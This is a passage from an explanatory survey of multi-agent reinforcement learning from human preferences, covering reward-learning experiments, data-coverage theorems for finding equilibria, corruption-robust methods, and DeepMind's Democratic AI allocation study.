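Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated games. Three come from a collection called the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, in which agents move around a plane:

- In Spread, the agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding.
- In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a target that only the other one knows, so they have to communicate.
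- In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey.

In the fourth game, Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a small kitchen. The researchers trained the agents on a mixture of expert, weaker and random play, and generated the labels from the games' true returns. The table gives the average return over ten training runs, with and without the penalty on jumps (higher is better).

| Game | With the penalty | Without it |
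|---|---|---|
| Spread | −20.82 ± 0.53 | −22.21 ± 0.72 |
| Reference | −18.89 ± 0.78 | −21.86 ± 0.73 |
| Tag | 28.88 ± 1.02 | 30.77 ± 0.57 |
| Overcooked | 238.89 ± 3.50 | 240 ± 0.00 |

Removing the penalty hurt performance in Spread and Reference but improved it slightly in Tag. Tag probably differs because its predators score only at the moment of a catch, so the true reward is spiky and smoothing it misplaces the credit. The Overcooked result is weak evidence either way, because the default penalty weight there was 0.001, compared with 1 in the other games.

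Choosing between reward models only by how well they predicted the labels would have picked the worse one in both Reference and Spread. In Reference, a penalty with a weight of 1 raised the label loss from 0.358 to 0.393, yet agents trained with the penalised model earned about 3 points more. The same happened on a smaller scale in Spread.

Comparing the predicted reward with the true reward step by step can also be misleading. In Overcooked, after both were standardised, the average squared difference between them was 2.04. Two unrelated sequences would give 2, so by this measure the model had learned nothing. Agents trained on its predicted reward still scored almost 240. Zhang and colleagues explain that rewarding cooks for cooking a dish or for serving it leads to nearly the same total, since each completed order involves both. Agents can therefore learn the right behaviour even when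 the predicted reward arrives at a different moment from the true one.

The term that keeps agents close to the recorded play had a larger effect in two of the games. Without it, the average return fell to 4.11 in Tag and to 0 in Overcooked.

The full method also did worse relative to random movement in larger teams. In Spread with four agents, it earned −31.13 per agent, far better than the −50.83 of agents moving at random. With seven agents, it earned −25.48, slightly worse than random movement at −23.62. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to the instability and complexity of multi-agent learning in general, but their test doesn't show how much of it came from the reward model.

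### Alternatives to the standard method

Other methods change what people judge or what training produces. DPM (Kang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two phases but collects preferences over agents as well as trajectories. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own judge. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) learns policies from the labels without fitting an explicit reward model. *M³HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses written comments instead of comparisons.

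| Work | What the judge provides | What training produces | Games tested | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A label for each agent | A reward for each agent, then policies | Particle games, Overcooked | Simulated from true returns |
| Mu and colleagues | A label from each agent's own judge | A reward for each agent, then policies | Particle games, a simulated phone factory | Hand-written rules |
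| Bui and colleagues | One label for the team | Action values and policies together | StarCraft battles, simulated robots | A rule based on data quality, or GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | Comments in ordinary language | Additions to an existing reward, then policies | Overcooked | People, with some simulated or model-written comments |

### Judging agents one at a time

Comparing agents with each other can help with credit assignment. In the box-carrying example, suppose a judge also says that agent 1 contributed more than agent 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this answer has a probability of 95% if the split is (3, 0), 50% if it is (1.5, 1.5) and 5% if it is (0, 3). Such comparisons can therefore distinguish the splits without an episode in which only one agent works. In the public goods game, the same question would identify a lone defector, who would get the same credit as everyone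 else under a team label.

Mu and colleagues object that such comparisons make little sense when agents have different jobs. In one of their test games, a speaker who can't move names a landmark, and a listener has to walk to it. There is no clear way to say which of them did more. They also think judging a whole team at once overwhelms people, especially when attackers, defenders and supporters all behave differently.

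In their method, each judge compares two segments of play but considers only how well one agent did its job, including how well it worked with the others. They fit a reward model to each judge's labels and train the agents on the sum of the predicted rewards. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they collect new labels during training, with 300 pairs per agent in each round. They also add a small penalty when a judge prefers a segment with a lower predicted total for the whole team.

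They prove that policies maximising the summed reward form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every agent receives the team's true reward. The proof assumes that the rewards are fitted perfectly and that judges prefer a change in an agent's policy exactly when it raises the team's return. It also assumes that when a change benefits one agent, according to its judge, the others never lose more than that agent gains. A social dilemma breaks this last condition if the judges look only at their own agents' earnings. In the four-player public goods game, for example, a player who withholds a coin gains 0.6, while the other three lose 1.2 in total.

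In the speaker and listener game, the trained agents matched agents that learned from the game's true rewards. In Spread, they learned slightly more slowly and performed slightly worse by the end. Mu and colleagues report a similar match in a simulated factory where three agents set the speed of successive production stages.

These results show that separate labels can be enough to learn a cooperative task. The particle-game experiments don't show that separate labels work better than team labels, because they included no method trained on team labels. The judges were programs that scored each agent by a formula. In Spread, the formula rewarded being close to landmarks and penalised collisions, much as the game's own reward does. Someone still had to define good behaviour for every agent, which preference learning is supposed to avoid.

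### Learning policies without a reward model

The two-phase method can fail when the policy exploits errors in the reward model or reaches situations that the model never saw. Bui and colleagues avoid the separate reward model by learning the value of actions directly from the labels. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking joint action $a$ in state $s$, including everything expected to follow, and let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$. The immediate reward is then the part of $Q$ that the next state's value doesn't account for:

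$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

For example, if an action is worth 10, the next state is worth 8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward is 2.8. Bui and colleagues replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model with the right-hand side of this equation. Training on the labels then adjusts $Q$ and $V$, and the policy follows from them. $V$ has to equal a kind of average of $Q$ over the actions in the data, weighted towards the better ones, so the two can't vary freely.

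Learning $Q$ for a team is hard because joint actions multiply quickly. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Bui and colleagues therefore build the team's values from local ones:

$$Q(s,a)=b+\sum_i w_i\,q_i(o_i,a_i),\qquad V(s)=b'+\sum_i w'_i\,v_i(o_i).$$

Each agent's $q_i$ and $v_i$ depend on its own observation $o_i$, and another network sets their weights according to the situation, whereas VDN gives every agent a weight of 1. The weights can't be negative, so raising an agent's local value never lowers the team's. The method uses a weighted sum rather than a more flexible network because the sum makes the training problem concave in the local values, so learning is more stable. Earlier work had also found that flexible networks overfitted small datasets.

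Each agent learns its policy by copying its own recorded actions, with more weight on actions from successful joint behaviour. The weight is $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the agents favour high-valued actions. If $\beta$ is 1, a joint action worth 1 point more than the state's value gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 1 point less gets a weight of 0.37.

Every agent uses the same team-level weight, so an agent that stood idle while its teammate succeeded is trained to copy that idleness with a high weight. This can average out over many recordings, because they also include the team's results when that agent worked. One of the theorems relating the local policies to the local values assumes that the recorded agents chose their actions independently in each state. If the teammate worked harder whenever this agent was idle, the data could make idleness look better than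 it was. Learning $Q$ instead of a reward also doesn't remove the original ambiguity, because different divisions of the team's value among the agents can still fit the same team labels.

The main tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. Bui and colleagues took 2,000 pairs of recorded battles for each of 19 tasks. In each pair, they labelled as preferred the battle from the better dataset, such as one produced by expert agents. The win rates, averaged over the 19 tasks, were as follows.

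| Method | Average win rate with rule-based labels |
|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1% |
| The same approach with equal weights for all agents | 32.5% |
| Copying the preferred battles | 25.8% |
| Two-phase method | 24.4% |

The two-phase method, which Bui and colleagues describe as an offline counterpart of DPM, did slightly worse on average than copying the preferred battles. O-MAPL beat the two-phase method in all 19 tasks, which is more convincing than any single result because the win rates typically varied by about 20 percentage points. However, the two methods also trained their policies with different algorithms, so dropping the reward model may not explain the whole gap. Learning the weights instead of keeping them equal added less than 3 points.

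The differences were smaller in two of three tasks with simulated robots, where each agent controls part of a body. O-MAPL's average return in the Hopper task was 1,114, compared with 890 for the two-phase method, but their returns were closer in HalfCheetah, at 4,382 and 4,234.

When GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the StarCraft battles instead, O-MAPL's average win rate rose to 38.5%, improving in 18 of the 19 tasks. Bui and colleagues consider this a promising way to produce labels cheaply. But the rule it outperformed was crude, because it ranked any battle from the better dataset higher, even one that went badly, while GPT-4o could use details such as the units' remaining health. The test also had a clear goal, winning the battle, so it doesn't show whether a language model's judgements about the fair division of money would match people's.

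### Comments instead of comparisons

A comparison shows only which of two episodes was better, while a person writing a comment can say which agent made a mistake and what it should do instead. In Wang and colleagues' method, training pauses up to five times so a person can watch videos of the agents and write comments. GPT-4o identifies the agent each comment is about and turns the comment into a reward using one of several templates. For example, if a person says that the red chef should fetch the onion, the chef's new reward is the negative of its distance from the onion.

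A reward like this can be exploited, since the chef could maximise it by standing next to the onion. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the new rewards with the game's original one. Each new reward starts with a moderate weight, and older ones gradually lose weight. After the next training period, the system checks whether the agents' score on the original reward has improved. If it has, the newest reward gains weight; if not, it loses weight.

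They tested this in a version of Overcooked with three agents, who earn 200 points for delivering the correct salad. In a kitchen divided by a counter, with a three-vegetable recipe, the average returns were:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments only at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Comments used without sorting them by agent and template | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Sorted comments with no adjustment of weights | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
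| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Comments made throughout were much more useful than comments made only at the start, probably because people could respond to mistakes as they appeared. Wang and colleagues also compared the method with hand-written rewards for intermediate steps such as chopping. After 400 training iterations, the full method scored 164.8, the best hand-written reward 68.9, and training on the original reward alone 19.2. These scores shouldn't be compared directly with those in the table, because the full method scored differently there even though the kitchen and recipe were the same.

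To test the effect of poor feedback, the researchers simulated a person who wrongly told the agents that they had finished the task and had nothing to improve. These agents ended up performing slightly worse than agents trained without comments. The researchers also replaced the human comments with comments from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model that can process video. Its advice was often vague, such as telling the agents to coordinate better, and helped little, though newer models may do better.

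The protection against bad comments depends on an original reward that the designer trusts, and in a social dilemma there may not be one. Suppose the original reward in the public goods game is each agent's own earnings, and a comment leads one agent to contribute while the others don't. That agent's earnings fall, so the system reduces the weight of a comment that was good for the group. Using the group's earnings as the original reward would prevent this, but it requires the designer to decide in advance what the agents should aim for.

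### What the tests leave out

Of the experiments in the table, only Wang and colleagues' used feedback from real people, and their main text doesn't say how many took part. Bui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no datasets of human preferences existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning. One obstacle is the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues used 384,000 pairs of trajectories for each particle game. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate labelling each pair once would take 320 to 533 hours.

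All the games are also cooperative. Even in Tag, which normally has opposing sides, Zhang and colleagues fixed the prey's policy and trained only the predators, who share a goal. No agent being trained has a private payoff that it could increase at the team's expense, so good results in these games don't show that a method can handle a social dilemma.

The way Zhang and colleagues build their reward illustrates the difference. Suppose four players in a one-round public goods game label pairs of rounds by their own earnings. A network that takes only the state and a player's own contribution as input will learn that each coin contributed lowers that player's earnings by about 0.6. The coin also raises the other three players' earnings by 1.2 in total, but the network can't link this gain to the coin because its inputs for those players don't include it. The sum of the four predicted rewards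 therefore falls with every coin contributed, although the group's real earnings rise by 0.6. Agents trained on this sum would keep all their coins. If the network took all four contributions as input, the same labels and the same sum would lead agents to contribute everything.

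## Which comparisons the data must contain

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't find out about behaviour outside them. In theory, this is only a mild restriction for a single agent, which can learn to play well from recordings of good play. With several agents, a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium only if no agent would gain by abandoning it on its own, and recordings of good joint play may not show whether one would.

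### Two games that look the same

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect in one of these games.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 each | 1 each | Defector 5, cooperator 0 |
| B | 3 each | 1 each | Defector 0, cooperator 2 |

Game A is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In Game B, each player always earns more by cooperating, so the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation.

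Suppose that the dataset compares only the two matched outcomes, and that each player's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with that player's points as the scores. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 points more than mutual defection in both games, so players prefer it 88% of the time in both. No algorithm could tell from these labels which game the players were in, however many labels it had.

An algorithm that settles on mutual cooperation is right in Game B, but in Game A each player could then gain 2 points by defecting. If it settles on mutual defection, which is right in Game A, each player could gain 1 point by cooperating in Game B. The best compromise is for each player to cooperate with a probability of about 58%, but each could still gain 0.91 points on average by always defecting in Game A or always cooperating in Game B.

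Comparing mutual cooperation with a lone defection would distinguish Game A from Game B. The defector prefers the lone defection 88% of the time in Game A, but prefers mutual cooperation 95% of the time in Game B. Comparing mutual defection with a lone cooperation also helps. The lone cooperator prefers mutual defection 73% of the time in Game A and the lone cooperation 73% of the time in Game B.

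With these extra labels, an algorithm can correctly conclude that both agents should defect in Game A, even though both would earn more by cooperating. Better data help it find the equilibrium of the preferences the labels express, which here concern each player's own earnings. Asking about the group's earnings instead would make mutual cooperation the equilibrium, as in the public goods game, so a designer has to choose the right question as well as collect the right comparisons.

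### Three levels of coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, set out three conditions on a dataset. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that agents following the joint policy $\pi$ reach state $s$ and take the joint action $a$ there, and let $d^{\rho}(s,a)$ be the same probability for the agents in the recordings. The data cover $\pi$ if

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\rho}(s,a)}<\infty$$

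for every state and joint action that $\pi$ can produce. In other words, anything that $\pi$ sometimes does must also have some chance of appearing in the recordings. The size of the ratio matters too. If a policy always takes a joint action that appears in 1% of the recordings, the ratio is 100, and an algorithm needs more data than it would if the action were common.

- Single-policy coverage means that the data cover an equilibrium $\pi^*$.
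- Unilateral coverage means that the data cover $\pi^*$ and also every joint policy in which one agent does something else while the others keep to $\pi^*$.
- Uniform coverage means that the data cover every joint action in every state.

In Game B, single-policy coverage requires only mutual cooperation. Unilateral coverage adds the two outcomes with a lone defector, and uniform coverage also adds mutual defection. The difference between unilateral and uniform coverage is much larger in bigger games. One round of the four-player public goods game, where each player contributes between 0 and 10 coins, has 14,641 joint actions. For an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, unilateral coverage requires only 41 of them, the equilibrium itself and every one-player deviation from it.

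Single-policy coverage is enough for one agent, because a cautious learner can avoid unrecorded actions and still match the best policy in the data. It is not enough for several agents, because the rewards that unrecorded actions would have brought determine whether the recorded policy was an equilibrium.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that preference labels are informative only about differences between two trajectories, so the dataset must also contain pairs that differ in the right ways. If every pair contained two episodes with a lone defector, the dataset would cover lone defection, but the labels wouldn't show how it compares with mutual cooperation.

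### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues proved two theorems about learning an equilibrium from preference labels alone. One shows that single-policy coverage is not enough. For any algorithm, there is a game in which the learned policy stays a fixed distance from equilibrium, no matter how many comparisons the algorithm receives. The proof constructs games that are identical on all the recorded behaviour but have different equilibria, as Games A and B do.

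Cui and Du had already shown that leaving one joint action out of the data can prevent an algorithm from reliably finding an equilibrium, even when the dataset contains actual rewards. In their example, two players with opposed goals each have two actions, and the data cover three of the four joint actions. The reward for the missing one could be 0 or 1, and the two possibilities have different equilibria. Even with unlimited data on the other three, no algorithm can guarantee that the players' combined gain from switching strategies is less than 0.25, in a game whose rewards range from 0 to 1.

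The positive theorem of Zhang and colleagues is that unilateral coverage is enough. They adapted an algorithm from *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022). It fits a reward for each agent and works out how far the true reward could plausibly be from the fitted one. Then it examines every joint policy $\pi$. For each agent, it makes a low estimate $\underline V_i(\pi)$ of what the agent earns under $\pi$ and a high estimate $\overline V_i^{\dagger}(\pi)$ of what the agent could earn by switching to its best response. The sum of the differences,

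$$\widehat{\text{Gap}}(\pi)=\sum_i\big[\overline V_i^{\dagger}(\pi)-\underline V_i(\pi)\big],$$

is very likely to be at least as large as the true distance from equilibrium. The algorithm picks the policy for which this sum is smallest.

The proof first shows that the sum is small at the true equilibrium. No agent can gain by switching there, and under unilateral coverage the data include both the equilibrium and every possible switch from it, so the high and low estimates are close together. The algorithm picks a policy whose sum is no larger, so that policy's true distance from equilibrium is also small.

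This algorithm is not computationally efficient, because it has to compare all joint policies. The one-round public goods game has 14,641 deterministic joint policies, and it would have about 214 million if players could condition their contributions on which of two states they were in. The theorem shows that the data contain enough information to find an equilibrium, but it doesn't provide a practical way to do so.

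### Exceptions in both directions

According to *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023), unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case. The paper derives guarantees from less data for some games. Sometimes the data only needs to cover each agent's most promising deviation. Suppose the rules of a game limit everyone to 3 points, and the designer knows that mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Nobody can gain by defecting, so the data doesn't need to include examples of defection.

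Other algorithms need more data. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) analyses a method that builds a model of the game from the recordings and then solves the model. Unilateral coverage is enough for this method if the modelled game has only one equilibrium, but otherwise the method may need uniform coverage. In Game B, for example, unilateral coverage leaves out mutual defection. If the model estimates that each player earns 4 from mutual defection, then mutual defection becomes a second equilibrium of the model, and the method might choose it. The algorithm behind the positive theorem would avoid this mistake because it uses low estimates for earnings that the data don't cover.

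### Testing different mixtures of recordings

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the mix of play in the data affects trained agents. They prepared four sets of recordings, ranging from one with expert, weaker and random play to one with only expert play. As in their other experiments, a program labelled the pairs using the games' true returns.

In Overcooked, agents trained on the diversified mixture earned 238.89 on average, while agents trained only on expert play earned 3.36. The two other mixtures gave 221.80 and 35.26. In Spread, the choice of mixture made little difference.

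The Overcooked result is strong evidence that comparing experts with experts is a poor way to learn a reward, but it is weaker evidence for the theorems. Two expert episodes usually have similar returns, so their label carries little information about what made either of them good. The same problem would arise when learning a reward model for a single agent. The diversified mixture also contained several kinds of worse play, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from episodes in which just one agent deviated.

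The games are a further limitation, because the agents being trained shared a goal, even in Tag with its fixed prey. The best joint policy is then an equilibrium, since no agent can raise its own return without raising everyone's. Games A and B differ in whether one agent would profit at another's expense, and here none could. The theorems concern general-sum games, in which agents' goals can partly conflict, so these experiments don't test them directly. A direct test would train agents on a social dilemma, using data with and without recorded deviations, and then measure how much each agent could gain by switching policies.

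Later datasets don't fill this gap. Bui and colleagues drew their pairs from collections of poor, medium and expert play. A pair that compares an expert team with a poor one resembles a comparison of mutual cooperation with mutual defection, because the whole team changes at once. Weak play may happen to include some deviations by a single agent, but the design doesn't ensure that every important one appears.

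### Keeping agents close to the data

Even a varied dataset leaves out most joint actions, and agents can exploit the reward model's errors about the missing ones. The usual protection is pessimism, which means assuming that unfamiliar behaviour is worse than the model predicts.

The positive theorem relies on low estimates for this purpose, but they are difficult to compute for a neural network. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler form of pessimism by adding the term $\beta\log\pi_b(s,a)$ to the team's reward. If $\beta$ is 1, this term subtracts 0.7 from the reward for a joint action that the recorded agents took half the time, and 4.6 for one that they took 1% of the time. The agents will choose the rarer action only if they expect it to bring at least 3.9 more in reward, which is a lot when each agent's predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

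Without this term, returns collapsed in Tag and Overcooked, even though the same kind of reward model could train skilled Overcooked agents that stayed near the data. But the term also discourages agents from taking rare actions that are better.

More recent theory uses a related penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi^{\text{ref}})$ and measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$. In Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, each player maximises

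$$\mathbb{E}[r_i]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\pi_i^{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where a larger $\eta$ makes the penalty weaker. Chen and Zhang use the reference policy to deal with an awkward feature of unilateral coverage. To check whether a dataset covers the deviations from an equilibrium, a designer has to know the equilibrium, which is what the training is supposed to find. They require the data to cover one-player deviations from the reference policy instead. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) points out that the reference can be the policy that generated the recordings, so the designer can estimate the coverage before training.

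Chen and Zhang prove that the distance from equilibrium then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in earlier work. Four times as much data therefore cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained the same rate for multi-step games between two opposed players.

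These results don't apply directly to preference learning, because their datasets contain numerical rewards. Chen and Zhang's bound also includes the factor $e^{\eta m}$ for $m$ players, which for four players is about 55 when $\eta=1$ and about 3,000 when $\eta=2$. Keeping the bound small therefore requires a small $\eta$, and so a strong penalty, which changes the equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy in Game A cooperates 90% of the time. The players then cooperate 64% of the time at equilibrium with $\eta=1$ and 20% of the time with $\eta=3$. Without the penalty they would never cooperate. The extra cooperation comes from the reference policy, so if the recorded agents had mostly defected, the penalty would favour defection.

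### When some of the labels are false

So far we have assumed that labellers are honest and make only random mistakes. Nika and colleagues study an attacker who sees the whole dataset and then changes the trajectories, labels or both in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. Unlike a strategic labeller, who misreports to get a preferred policy, the attacker needs no motive, so the guarantees have to hold for any such alteration.

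An attacker can do the most damage by reversing labels on the types of comparison that are rare in the dataset. Suppose only 40 of 2,000 comparisons from Game A show a lone defection. An attacker who controls 2% of the data can reverse the labels on those 40 and make lone defection look unattractive, so that the game resembles Game B. Reversing 40 of the comparisons between mutual cooperation and mutual defection would hardly matter if there were nearly 2,000 of them.

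The algorithms of Nika and colleagues first fit each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the comparisons that fit worst. They then choose the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap, much as in the positive theorem. For $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, the bounds on the distance from equilibrium have roughly the following form, leaving out factors for episode length, number of features and coverage quality.

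| Coverage of the clean data | Bound on the distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Uniform | $n\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}+n/\sqrt m$ |
| Unilateral | $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}+n/\sqrt m$ |

Collecting more comparisons reduces only the $n/\sqrt m$ term and leaves the corruption term unchanged. The corruption term is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ under uniform coverage and proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under unilateral coverage, so reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% cuts it to about a quarter in the first case but only to half in the second. Nika and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could improve on the square root.

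The omitted factors can be large. In the full theorem for uniform coverage, the corruption term grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, and for ten steps the exponential factor alone is at least 22,000. The theory also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features. It is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of coverage than for predicting how much corruption a real dataset could tolerate.

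Both procedures are also intractable, because they search over all joint policies. Nika and colleagues therefore offer a third, which looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal can coordinate the players, as a traffic light does, and no player would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore it. In Games A and B the answer is the same as before, because each game has an action that is always better. In other games this condition can be much weaker than the one for a Nash equilibrium. The third procedure keeps the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but more slowly than an exponential. Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

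### A checklist of deviations to sample

A designer can't record every deviation in a long game, but can include the ones most likely to change the answer.

- Record a reference joint policy, such as the agents' current behaviour, and then record episodes in which one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs. The others should keep the same policy and not the same actions, so that if they normally punish a defector, the recording shows the punishment.
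- Repeat this for every role. Four players with the same endowment can share recordings of one player's deviations, but a player with a larger endowment needs separate ones.
- For each role, include an agent that takes as much as it can, one that contributes everything, one that stands idle and one that acts at random. In the public goods game, record intermediate contributions as well as 0 and 10 coins.
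- Vary the timing. An agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects may earn more than one that defects from the start.
- Start from each plausible equilibrium. In a social dilemma, this means recording a lone defector among cooperators and a lone cooperator among defectors.
- Pair each deviation with an episode of the reference policy that starts in the same state, and ask for a separate label for each agent's outcome if the aim is to find an equilibrium among their individual preferences.
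- Collect labels on rare deviations from several judges, so that no single judge controls the only evidence about them.
- After training, fix all but one of the agents' policies and train the remaining agent to earn as much as possible against them. If it finds a profitable deviation, add recordings of it to the dataset, collect labels and train again.

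## Training an allocation rule on players' votes

A designer can't retrain human players but can train the rule that divides what they produce. This line of work began with *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind, trained a neural network to divide a common fund in the way that would win the most votes from simulated players. They then had thousands of real people play under the network's rule and a rival rule, and vote for the one they wanted to play under again.

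### The investment game

The game is the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, except that players can have unequal endowments and the rule for dividing the fund can vary. Each round, the head player receives 10 coins and the three tail players receive an equal amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. For example, a group's endowments are [10, 4, 4, 4] if each tail player receives 4. The head player is chosen at random, and endowments stay the same throughout a session.

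Each session had 34 rounds. In the first 10, the players shared the fund equally. They then played 10 rounds under "referee" A and 10 under "referee" B. One referee applied the network's rule and the other the rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. The players then voted and played four final rounds under one of the two referees. Sessions took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, depending on how many coins a player earned.

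Nobody told the players how either referee worked, so they had to work out the rule from the results. After each round, a screen showed what everyone had contributed, what an equal split would have paid and what the referee paid. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have responded differently to a verbal explanation.

### Three hand-written rules

Three of the rival rules take their names from political philosophy. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s contribution, $e_i$ the player's endowment and $C$ the sum of all contributions. Let $\rho_i=c_i/e_i$ be the fraction of the endowment that player $i$ contributes, and $P$ the sum of these fractions over the four players. The payouts $y_i$ are as follows.

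- Under the strict egalitarian rule, $y_i=1.6\,C/4$, so everyone receives the same amount.
- Under the libertarian rule, $y_i=1.6\,c_i$, so players get back their own contributions with the growth added.
- Under the liberal egalitarian rule, $y_i=1.6\,C\,\rho_i/P$. The idea is that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting advantages, so a tail player who contributes 4 coins out of 4 receives as much as a head player who contributes 10 out of 10.

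Suppose that in one round at [10, 4, 4, 4], the tail players contribute everything and the head player contributes 5 coins. The 17 coins in the fund grow to 27.2. The strict egalitarian rule pays each player 6.8. The libertarian rule pays the head player 8 and each tail player 6.4. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The head player therefore gets a seventh of the fund, or 3.9 coins, and each tail player gets two sevenths, or 7.8.

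The next table adds the coins the head player keeps and shows what happens if the head player contributes more or less, while the tail players still contribute everything.

| Rule | Head contributes 0 | Head contributes 5 | Head contributes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Head 14.8, tails 4.8 each | Head 11.8, tails 6.8 each | Head 8.8, tails 8.8 each |
| Libertarian | Head 10, tails 6.4 each | Head 13, tails 6.4 each | Head 16, tails 6.4 each |
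| Liberal egalitarian | Head 10, tails 6.4 each | Head 8.9, tails 7.8 each | Head 8.8, tails 8.8 each |

The libertarian rule removes the social dilemma but preserves the inequality, and the tail players gain nothing from the head player's wealth. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the tail players a strong reason to contribute. When the head player contributes 5 coins and the other tail players contribute everything, a tail player gets back about 1.9 to 2.0 coins for each coin contributed. But the head player does best by contributing nothing.

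That last problem depends on how poor the tail players are. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if everyone else contributes everything, the head player gains from doing the same only when the tail players have more than 5 coins each. When all four players have 10 coins each, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical.

Players' behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. In Koster and colleagues' first experiment, head players' contributions rose over the rounds under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule with unequal endowments, tail players quickly learned to contribute, while head players' contributions stayed flat. Head players also contributed less under that rule when the tail players were poorer. A rule could therefore lose votes by letting people free-ride, by leaving large inequalities, or by taking so much from the head player that the fund shrinks.

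### Virtual players and virtual votes

A network that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people could play. Koster and colleagues therefore recorded games from about 4,000 pilot participants and trained virtual players to imitate them. Each virtual player is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds. It takes in all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts from the latest round and gives a probability for each number of coins, from 0 to 10, that its player might contribute next. Amounts above the player's endowment are ruled out. Training raised the probabilities of the contributions people had made. The researchers chose the network's settings by checking its predictions on 384 new people.

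The virtual players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout relative to endowment, $y_i/e_i$. If $R^A$ is a player's total of these relative payouts over ten rounds under rule A, and $R^B$ is the total under rule B, the voting model gives the probability of a vote for A as

$$p(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R^A-R^B)}}.$$

This vote model has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model. A tail player with an endowment of 4 who receives 4 more coins in total under A has a difference of 1 and an 80% probability of voting for A. A head player would need 10 more coins to reach the same probability. The exact slope, 1.4, mattered little, since a wide range of values led to similar allocation rules.

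The model counts what the fund pays out but not the coins a player keeps. A player who contributes one more coin and gets exactly one back is no richer, yet the model predicts more support for the rule that paid out the coin. The network could therefore gain predicted votes just by encouraging contributions.

Imitation also has a weakness similar to the coverage problem in offline learning. The pilot participants had played under other rules, so a new rule could lead the virtual players into situations that no person had faced. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) calls this a paradox of the approach, because a designer needs good models of people to find a good rule, but needs the rule to collect the data for those models. In the 2022 study, the researchers dealt with this by repeatedly testing the trained rule on new people, adding those games to the data and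 training again.

### Choosing the opponent

To train a network to win votes, the researchers also had to choose what it would run against. They placed the three hand-written rules in a family with two adjustable numbers, $v$ and $w$:

$$y_i=1.6\Big(v\,\frac{C}{P}\big[w\rho_i+(1-w)\bar\rho_{-i}\big]+(1-v)\big[w c_i+(1-w)\bar c_{-i}\big]\Big).$$

Here $\bar c_{-i}$ and $\bar\rho_{-i}$ are the averages of the other three players' contributions and fractions. The parameter $w$ sets how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution, and $v$ sets how much the rule measures contributions as fractions of endowments rather than in coins. Setting $w=1$ and $v=0$ gives the libertarian rule, and setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule. When $w=1/4$, every player receives the same payout, which is the strict egalitarian rule.

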